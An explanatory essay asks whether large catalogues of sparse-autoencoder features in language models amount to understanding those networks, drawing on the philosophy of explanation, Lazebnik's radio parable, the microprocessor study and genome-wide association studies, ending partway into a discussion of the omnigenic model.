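# Counting Features and Circuits Versus Understanding Neural Networks

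## Neurons, features, circuits and their labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, based on what happens inside it. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, so researchers have to reconstruct the steps it carries out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: cutting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The first step has scaled extremely well. In 2023 the AI company OpenAI published a list of about 300,000 labelled parts of a single model, and a Google DeepMind collection from the end of 2025 contains well over a hundred million parts. Researchers disagree about how much of the networks such lists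 explain.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of their neurons has a separate activation for every token.

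The obvious way to study a network is to look at the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly and write down what those inputs have in common. This sometimes works, but often the inputs seem to have nothing in common. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in large language models seem rarely to match one clean concept, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

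That paper also proposed the superposition hypothesis, the explanation that most of the field adopted. A feature here is a direction in a network's activations, a particular mixture of activity across many neurons, that represents one concept. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model can use far more concepts than that. Once features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, by the pigeonhole principle that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) invokes. This causes little interference as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because two features with overlapping directions seldom interfere if they almost never occur together. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for sharing, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent ones may need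 directions that overlap less with others.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to observe this. In one experiment, a network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a pentagon.

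A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how sharing neurons between concepts can cause errors. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and must represent three concepts: bridges, cooking and tennis. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with bridges at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and tennis at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about bridges alone sets the neurons to (1, 0). Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the cooking direction and adding the products gives a cooking score of −0.5, which a ReLU correctly turns into zero. A text about both bridges and cooking sets the neurons to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those concepts then scores about 0.5 when it should score 1. This error is called interference. The neurons are also hard to label, because the first goes up for bridges and down for the other two concepts, while the second goes up for cooking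 and down for tennis, so no single word describes what either represents.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that ordinary, mostly fixable faults produced the classic examples. Sharkey and colleagues point out that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition either. In practice, most entries in a feature catalogue are whatever directions a particular training method returned.

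### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Even if the directions exist, nobody knows in advance which ones a given network uses. To look for them, researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Anthropic applied to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

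They ran the model on a large body of text and recorded its activations at one place, halfway through, in the residual stream. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. For each token this gives a list of numbers, *x*. The SAE's encoder multiplies *x* by learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a ReLU, which yields one number for every entry in a long dictionary of features. That number is the feature's activation, *f*, and for almost every feature it is zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset, to get *x̂*, a rebuilt version of *x*. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible. When every direction has length 1, the loss for one token is:

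L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature activation, so that training favours descriptions that use few features at a time. The researchers fix the number of features in the dictionary, n, before training starts.

The two neurons from the earlier example show why the loss needs both terms. Suppose a text sets them to (−1, 1.74) and the SAE has three entries that match the three directions exactly. The SAE can rebuild these activations with cooking at 2 and everything else at 0, or with bridges at 1, cooking at 3 and tennis at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions sum to zero. Both descriptions give zero reconstruction error. But with λ at 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training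 pushes the SAE towards the first.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the result a little. Lowering the cooking activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the sparsity term by 0.005, so minimising the loss makes the activation slightly too weak. Later designs avoid this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity term and kept only the *k* largest feature activations for each token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gave each feature its own threshold and penalised the number of active features, whatever their strength. They also call the dictionary entries "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts the entries may or may not match.

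On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of a dictionary of up to 34 million, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the real ones. Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to images of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. When Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the preceding layers, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less for 82 percent of them.

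### Circuits, labels and interventions

A circuit is a set of neurons, attention heads or features, with their connections, that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) uses induction as an illustration, which takes two heads working in sequence. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again, "Sally" is a good guess for the next word. A head in an early layer records at each token's position which token came before it. A head in a later layer uses those records to find the position just after the first "Aunt" and raises the probability of "Sally", the word at that position.

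A label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what a neuron or feature responds to or does. People write labels by hand for small sets of neurons or features. For large sets, researchers collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and ask a language model for their common theme. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives an example in which passages about childhood memories, a deep appreciation for science and a rewarding career lead to the label "Personal experiences or opinions". The survey also lists many ways to score a label, most of which test how well it predicts the activations. As of late 2025, describing arbitrary circuits fully automatically was still an open problem.

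A proposed circuit is a claim about cause and effect, and so is a label that describes what a feature does. Researchers test such claims by intervening in the network while it runs.

To ablate a part of a network, researchers remove its activation, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, and see how the output changes. If a model writes French just as well after its supposed French feature is ablated, then either the label is wrong or another part of the network can do the same job.

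Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" when an activation is copied in from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then that activation was enough to change which city the model named.

Steering means adding or amplifying a feature's direction while a model runs, to change its output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet's replies began to identify the model as the bridge.

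### How the catalogues grew

The first very large catalogue listed neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI turned to features in models then in commercial use.

Both of those models were closed to outsiders, so researchers next trained SAEs on models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models, using about 15 percent as much computing power as it had taken to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Llama Scope followed for Meta's Llama 3.1. Google DeepMind (2025) then released Gemma Scope 2, which it described as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date. In May 2026 the developers of the Chinese Qwen models published *Qwen-Scope*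 (2026). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these open collections and adds another.

| Date | Model and source | Entries | How labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-2 XL (Bills and colleagues) | 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 labelled all of them |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features | Claude 3 Opus labelled random samples; researchers studied selected features by hand |
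| June 2024 | GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million features | A public viewer shows activating texts |
| July 2024 | Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind) | More than 30 million features | Later studies used GPT-4o-mini |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope, in He and colleagues) | About 16 million features | GPT-4o wrote labels |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes (McDougall and colleagues) | About 157 million features | Release consists of trained SAEs, for others to label |
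| May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (*Qwen-Scope*) | About 26 million features | Language models summarise activating texts, or researchers compare contrasting sets of texts |

The totals for Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope* are the length of each dictionary multiplied by the number of layers and by the number of places in each layer where the developers trained an SAE. They include each combination once and leave out transcoders, which are related models that imitate a layer's computation. *Qwen-Scope* includes two versions of many of its SAEs, which differ only in how many features may be active at once. Counting both versions raises its total to about 37 million.

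Some entries in an SAE hardly count as features because they rarely or never activate. In Anthropic's largest SAE, 65 percent of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Gao and colleagues changed the training method and cut the share of such dead features to 7 percent in their GPT-4 SAE. Features can also go unlabelled. He and colleagues trained SAEs on three Qwen3 models and tested one feature in each of the two smaller models for its effect on refusals, but left automatic labelling to future work.

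Model size no longer prevents researchers from collecting activations in bulk. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it had recorded 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

The GPT-2 XL catalogue is complete in that every neuron has a label, but OpenAI's announcement of the same title said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Templeton and colleagues had about a hundred times as many entries but still called their set of features incomplete, and wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture the model's computations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and found it necessary to separate four tasks, since success at one does not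 imply success at another: recovering a network's features, describing them, identifying the computations the network uses, and putting features to practical use. The number of entries in the largest catalogue grew about five hundredfold between May 2023 and December 2025, which raises the question of whether a longer list means a better-explained model.

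## The difference between listing a system's parts and understanding it

A list of parts can be correct in every entry and still explain very little. *Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird guidebook. Its descriptions may be accurate enough to identify any bird in the garden, but they don't explain how a species develops or why it behaves as it does. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to add. Two of their proposals suit neural networks well because researchers study the inside of a network by looking for mechanisms and by changing something to see what happens.

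### Mechanisms and what-if questions

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain result from certain starting conditions. In biology the entities are things like cells and molecules, and the activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. A list of the cells, molecules and receptors would leave out the releasing, drifting and binding, as well as the fact that the two cells have to be close together for the molecules to arrive.

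In a mechanism that runs from A to B to C, most of the explanation is in the arrows, which stand for activities. If nobody can name one of those activities, the account has a gap, and Machamer and colleagues call such an account a sketch. One of their examples is a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It included the energy source and the place in the cell where proteins form, but no step that could put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included such a step, in which amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes in RNA. This explained the order, but it was wrong, because the RNA in question turned out to be too similar across species to have such different holes. An account with no gaps can still be false, so it also needs to be tested.

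According to Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation of why a quantity E has the value e consists of a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C. Together they must yield e, and the generalisation must also give the values that E would take if someone changed C. For example, heating a sealed container of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10 percent. The gas law explains the rise because it also gives the pressure at 360 kelvin, or in a container half the size. By contrast, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, since he would not become pregnant without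 them either.

Woodward's test also separates causes from mere predictors. A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. To find out whether the barometer influences storms, Woodward imagines picking readings with a random number generator and nailing the dial in place at each one. Storms would then come and go regardless of the dial. Woodward calls this kind of change an intervention. It sets one variable from outside and can affect the outcome only through that variable.

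A feature's label in a catalogue can explain one outcome but not another. Suppose a feature is labelled "French text", and its activation drops to zero when researchers replace a French passage with an English translation. The language of the passage then explains why the feature was active, but this doesn't show that the feature explains why the model replies in French. The model may recognise French in some other way, and the feature may respond to French without affecting the reply.

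### What interpretability researchers count as an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar ideas to neural networks and set four conditions.

An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning it must be about the network itself. A chatbot also includes other software, such as search tools and a procedure for picking each token, so an explanation of how the whole chatbot behaves is not model-level.

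The explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions must exist in the network. A rule of thumb that helps people guess the outputs but corresponds to nothing inside the network does not qualify.

An explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, with an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. This rules out correlations, appeals to general laws, and statements of purpose such as "the heart is for pumping blood".

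Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would count against it.

A catalogue of labelled features is model-level, and its labels are falsifiable because anyone can check them on new text. The entries are ontic only if the network uses the directions the SAE found. But a plain list cannot be causal-mechanistic, because it contains no steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. For the steps to match, the values *sᵢ* that the explanation gives for each layer *i* must be close to the network's real activations *xᵢ* at that layer, over some chosen range of inputs. Suppose a network correctly answers that 27 + 15 is 42. It may have added the units, carried the one and added the tens, or it may have memorised the answer during training.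 Both explanations give the same outputs on sums from the training data, so researchers have to look at the intermediate activations to choose between them.

An explanation of a neural network can't both match the network perfectly and be simple enough for a person to grasp. The weights of any network that researchers can download already describe it with perfect accuracy, but the weights are what researchers want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression, meaning a shorter description that still lets someone predict what the network will do. They add that being shorter is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

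### Five claims that an entry can support

People who cite a catalogue entry may be making any of several claims. The table lists five for an invented feature labeled "medical emergencies" in a chatbot's language model.

| Claim | In the example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| When the part is active | The feature is active on texts about strokes, heart attacks and poisoning | Give a judge only the label and ask which new texts activate the feature |
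| How it differs from other parts | It is inactive on texts about routine check-ups, which activate other medical features | Ask the judge to tell its texts apart from those of the most similar features |
| What it causes | It makes the model more likely to advise calling an ambulance | Ablate the feature, or steer with it, and compare the replies |
| How it combines with other parts | It leads to that advice only if a feature for real events is also active | Change the two features separately and together, and trace the connections between them |
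| What the model will do on new inputs | A novelist who wants a scene about a stroke will get the scene, without the advice | Write down predictions for unfamiliar kinds of request, then run the model |

Each of these claims can be true without the one below it. For example, a label may predict the feature's activity almost perfectly when the judge only has to tell medical emergencies from football reports and tax advice. The label "medicine" would do about as well on that test, and it would also fit dozens of other features.

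The label may also distinguish the feature from others and still be wrong about its effects. Suppose that whether the model mentions an ambulance depends instead on a feature for phrases such as "can't breathe". Ablating the "medical emergencies" feature would then not change the advice, even though that feature is active in every conversation where the advice appears.

Now suppose that ablating the feature cuts the share of emergency messages that receive the advice from 80 percent to 20. We would know that the feature helps cause the advice, but not why a frightened parent gets it and a novelist doesn't, which depends on how the feature combines with others.

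Predicting a system's behaviour doesn't require understanding it, just as someone can use a barometer to predict storms without knowing what causes them. Someone who had only noticed that a model tends to give a certain kind of advice when a feature is active could predict its replies for months, but the predictions would fail once something broke the correlation. A correct prediction about an unfamiliar kind of input, or about the result of an intervention, is therefore better evidence of understanding than one about more of the same kind of text.

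Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt related criteria for when activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the model by changing the activations. For example, copying the relevant feature's activation from a conversation about a heart attack into one about a haircut should make the model more likely to suggest an ambulance. Texts that activate a feature can support only the claim that its activations carry information.

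### A radio and a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether a method produces understanding when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Two well-known papers avoid this problem by applying biologists' methods to devices that engineers already understand.

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik noticed that fields could seem to understand less as they accumulated facts. More than 23,000 papers had appeared on the tumour-suppressing protein p53, and its function seemed only more mysterious. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the contents into families by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that the music stops without a certain long metal object and names it the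 Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, and shows that the metal one is unnecessary. The argument continues until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio requires. (Presumably they are aerials for different wavebands.)

Eventually the biologists have catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of removing each component. Lazebnik grants that this could be enough to fix the radio if one component had visibly burnt out, since they could replace it with one from a working radio. But the radio also has adjustable components, and if several are out of tune, the biologists can't tell from their appearance or connections. An engineer's circuit diagram is more useful because it uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, but not its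 colour. Engineers can use the diagram to make calculations, and can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device.

The story is satire, so it shows only that a catalogue could fail in this way. The engineer also has an advantage, knowing what radios are for and how people build them. Interpretability researchers have the network's weights, so unlike the biologists, they know every setting in the system they study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran experiments to test what happens when researchers have that much information.

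Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, and written a simulator that tracks every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip.

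Engineers know what a good explanation of a processor looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them, and stores the result. The adding unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. For every module, engineers know how the outputs depend on the inputs.

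Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest, about 45 percent of the total, made no difference. A catalogue could correctly list some of those 186 transistors as necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, even though none of them specialises in *Donkey Kong*. Each one helps with a simple function, such as addition, that any program might need, and Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to carry over to other games.

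This result is more troubling than the barometer example because it is causal. Disabling the transistor does stop the game, so the entry meets Woodward's test. But we can use the entry to answer very few what-if questions, and we can't use it to predict what the transistor would do in a fourth game.

Labels based on activity were less reliable. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a visual neuron's firing rate might. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors, and they knew that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

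Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which somewhat resembles an SAE. It rebuilds the activity of all the transistors from a few components that can never be negative. They used six components, whereas an SAE may have millions. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These variables matter in the chip's real design, but Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

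"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges several limitations of its experiments. The simulations covered only ten seconds of each game, while the machine was starting up. Disabling parts of the chip would have been far more informative if the researchers could have made it repeat a single operation, or if they had had a theory that led them to look for adders. Interpretability researchers have more control over their experiments, because they can write thousands of prompts that differ in one respect and patch activations between them. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against particular ways of gathering data than against experiments that isolate one computation.

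Another difficulty is that people designed the processor as a hierarchy of modules. Scientists do not know whether the brain has such a structure, as the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out, and the same doubt applies to a trained network. If a network has no neat modules, a catalogue cannot fairly be faulted for failing to reveal them, and people might be unable to understand the network the way engineers understand a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

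### Why a longer list may not mean more understanding

The argument against counting entries has four premises:

1. Researchers often report progress in interpretability as a number of entries.
2. They can add an entry without testing what the part does.
3. Understanding a network requires knowing what its parts cause and how they work together.
4. That knowledge has grown more slowly than the catalogues.

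If these premises are all true, the number of entries is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the network. The premise about slower growth matters most. Without it, the argument shows only that a catalogue could grow while understanding stood still, and a measure with that weakness can still be useful. For example, larger libraries probably have more readers, even though a library could buy books that nobody reads.

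Researchers sometimes advertise feature counts, as He et al. did by putting "Millions" in a title, but these laboratories have not claimed that a list of features is an explanation. Templeton et al. called their catalogue incomplete, and OpenAI was just as frank about the limits of its labels. "Incomplete" can mean two things, however. If features are missing, a bigger dictionary may help. It would not help if nobody can check whether the features capture the model's computations, a problem Templeton et al. also acknowledged.

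A training run can add millions of features to a catalogue before anyone has examined one. Even untested, these features are a better starting point than a list of correlations. The SAE has to rebuild real activations from them, and later layers of the model take those activations as input. Researchers can also test each feature by removing or amplifying its direction. But the reconstruction error gives activity the same weight whether or not later layers use it, so a feature can reduce the error while having no effect on the model's output.

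The best objection to requiring an account of the parts' effects and organisation is that understanding comes in degrees. Philosophers have disagreed similarly about the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels in the cell's membrane but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver considers the model only a sketch, while others argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right level of detail depends on the purpose, since monitoring or steering a model may require less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. By this standard, a correct label for a part provides a little understanding, because it explains why that part becomes active.

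That seems right, so the premise is too strong if it implies that a catalogue contributes nothing to understanding. But understanding does not have to increase with the number of entries. With a million more labels, we would know when a million more parts are active, but we might still be unable to explain why the model gave any particular reply. Tracing how two features combine to produce the chatbot's ambulance advice would do more to explain that advice than labelling every other feature in the model.

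The premise that knowledge of effects and organisation has grown more slowly than catalogues is the hardest to support with numbers, because there is no agreed unit for that knowledge. The largest catalogue grew about five hundredfold while automatic descriptions of circuits lagged behind, but the slower growth of knowledge remains a general impression. Even if the impression is correct, the delay might be temporary. Defenders of catalogues argue that a list of parts has to come before an account of how they work, as it did in genetics.

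## What genomics learned from cataloguing variants linked to disease

Since the mid-2000s, geneticists have linked hundreds of thousands of DNA variants to diseases and other traits, usually without knowing what the variants do. Enough time has passed to see how much understanding these links have led to.

### How a genome-wide association study works

A human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four DNA bases. Most letters are the same in everyone, but at millions of positions some people have, say, a C where others have a T. Geneticists call such a position a variant. Because people inherit one copy of the genome from each parent, a person can have zero, one or two Cs at that position.

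A genome-wide association study (GWAS) reads a great many variants in a great many people, usually with a chip that checks selected positions, and tests the variants one at a time. For a measurement such as height, the researchers fit a line:

height = a + b × (number of Cs) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

The number b estimates the difference in height that goes with one extra C. The test also gives a p-value, which is the probability of getting a b at least this far from zero if the variant had no association with height. For a disease, researchers compare how common the C is in people with and without the disease.

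Suppose that C makes up 32 percent of the letters at one position in 10,000 people with a disease, and 30 percent in 10,000 people without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 65,000 tests, but a study that runs a million tests should expect about 15 of them by luck. If the percentages stayed the same in groups twice as large, the p-value would fall to about one in a billion, and luck would be an unlikely explanation even after a million tests.

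Scientists often accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05, but a million tests at that level would yield about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore usually divide 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the genome, and accept only p-values below 5 in 100 million. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the study to about 5 percent.

A variant that passes the test may still do nothing. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring letters tend to stay together for many generations. If everyone with a C at one position also has a G a little further along, the two letters will have exactly the same association with the disease, and a larger sample of the same population won't separate them. Usually the match is imperfect, and a statistical method called fine-mapping can estimate the probability that each variant in the group is the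 cause. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, applied fine-mapping to 100,526 GWAS. Only 24 percent of the 211,597 variants ranked as the best candidate in their group had a probability of 90 percent or more of being the cause.

Even when researchers are certain that a variant causes a disease, they still have to work out how. Most disease-associated variants lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. They probably act by raising or lowering the activity of some gene, which may be far away along the DNA.

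### How the catalogue grew

Reading DNA became cheap very quickly. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the official figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022, a fall by a factor of about 170,000. The cost dropped by 95 percent in the year after October 2007, as sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. These figures exclude some expenses, including the work of identifying variants and interpreting the results, so they don't show how much it costs to find out what the DNA does.

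The GWAS Catalog, the main public list of results, contained about 72,000 associations in September 2018. Its website listed 398,342 in July 2022, and *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* (2024) reported more than 625,000, for over 15,000 traits. By 2025 the total had passed a million.

Some of that growth comes from repeated studies of the same trait, and pooling their results can make a list less reliable. *A resource of “bottom-line” variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* (2026) compared all published associations for a trait with those from the largest single study. The full list had 12 percent more true positives and 55 percent more false positives.

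### Height and the missing heritability

Height shows how much a longer list of variants can explain, because it is easy to measure and researchers have studied it in very large samples. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in height. Yet the first 54 regions that GWAS found explained only about 5 percent, a result that *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* describes as very discouraging. Geneticists called the gap missing heritability. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* and *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* describe the work that followed, and Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) report the largest study in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*.

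| Year | People studied | Variants or regions found | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | More than 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | More than 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| 2018 | About 700,000 | 3,290 | About 24% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | About 40% in people of European ancestry |

The list of variants grew 224-fold, and the variation it explained grew eightfold. Much of the missing heritability came from common variants whose effects were too small for the early studies to detect. Rarer variants may account for some of the rest.

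The 12,111 variants fall into 7,209 stretches of DNA that together cover about 21 percent of the genome. Those stretches contain nearly all the influence that common variants have on height in people of European ancestry. As a check, Yengo and colleagues drew the same kind of map around a random set of similar variants, which captured only about 27 percent of that influence. The catalogue is about as complete as one of common variants gets, and the paper's title calls the map saturated. But Yengo and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the stretches more definitively to particular genes and causal variants.

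"Variation explained" refers only to differences between people. A gene that everyone has in the same form contributes nothing to those differences, even if it is essential for a child's development. Tsepilov and colleagues suggest that GWAS largely miss many of the cell's housekeeping genes for this reason, since natural selection removes most variants that would disrupt them.

### From association to mechanism: FTO and obesity

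In 2007, geneticists found the strongest association between common variants and obesity in a gene called FTO, short for "fat mass and obesity associated". The evidence pointed to a block of 89 variants that people tend to inherit together. All of them lie in introns, the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein. They don't change the FTO protein, so they probably change how active some gene is.

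Experiments on mice seemed to implicate FTO itself, the obvious candidate, but they showed only that the gene can affect body weight, not that the human variants act through it. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* recounts that fasting lowered the activity of the mouse version of the gene in the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite. Changing its activity there changed how much the mice ate. Mice with less of the gene's product had less fat, even when they ate as much as other mice or more.

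Doubts grew in 2014, when researchers studying how DNA folds inside the nucleus found that the region with the obesity variants touches the start of another gene, IRX3, hundreds of thousands of letters away along the chromosome. Interfering with IRX3 in the mouse hypothalamus also affected obesity, according to *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* (2017).

In 2015 Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues worked out how a change to one letter of DNA alters fat cells. According to *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants*, they first compared the region with maps of active DNA in 127 samples of human cells and tissues, and found a likely switch, 12,800 letters long, that was active in fat cells. Data on gene activity pointed to the precursors of fat cells, which can develop into either white cells that store fat or beige cells that burn it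 for heat. They then looked at which genes the switch contacts and which differ in activity between people with and without the risk variants, and this led them to IRX3 and a neighbouring gene, IRX5.

They then narrowed the 89 candidates to one, a position where a T has become a C. *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans* (Laber and Cox, 2015) singles out this step because the causal variant had been elusive until then. When the letter is T, a protein called ARID5B can attach to the switch and keep the activity of IRX3 and IRX5 low. When it is C, the protein loses its attachment site, both genes become more active, and the precursors tend to become cells that store fat, as *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* summarises. Claussnitzer's team also edited the single letter in human cells to check that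 it caused these effects.

It took eight years to get that far with the best-known obesity entry in the catalogue, and parts of the account are still uncertain. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* (2021) supports the account. When researchers deleted the matching stretch of mouse DNA, the activity of both genes changed and the mice gained less weight on a high-fat diet, although the effects on fat differed between parts of the body. The title of the 2017 paper on IRX3 conflicts with the 2015 account, in which more IRX3 means less browning. A 2021 review, *Irx3 and Irx5*, also considers a possible route through the hypothalamus.

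Large-scale methods still assign many of the region's associations to FTO. Tsepilov and colleagues used a machine-learning model to choose the most likely gene for each signal, and it linked FTO to 126 diseases, among the most for any gene. Some of those assignments may be right, but the model picked the gene nearest the signal 81 percent of the time, and almost half of those choices had no support from a change in a protein or data on gene activity.

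### Whether thousands of mechanisms would add up

If explaining one region takes years, it may not be worth explaining every region for a trait that has 7,209 of them. Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017 that most such regions have little to do with the trait specifically. In their omnigenic model, a small number of core genes affect a trait directly. For height, these might include genes that build cartilage. Every other gene active in the relevant cells is peripheral, and affects the trait only by slightly changing the activity of core genes through the network in which genes regulate one another.

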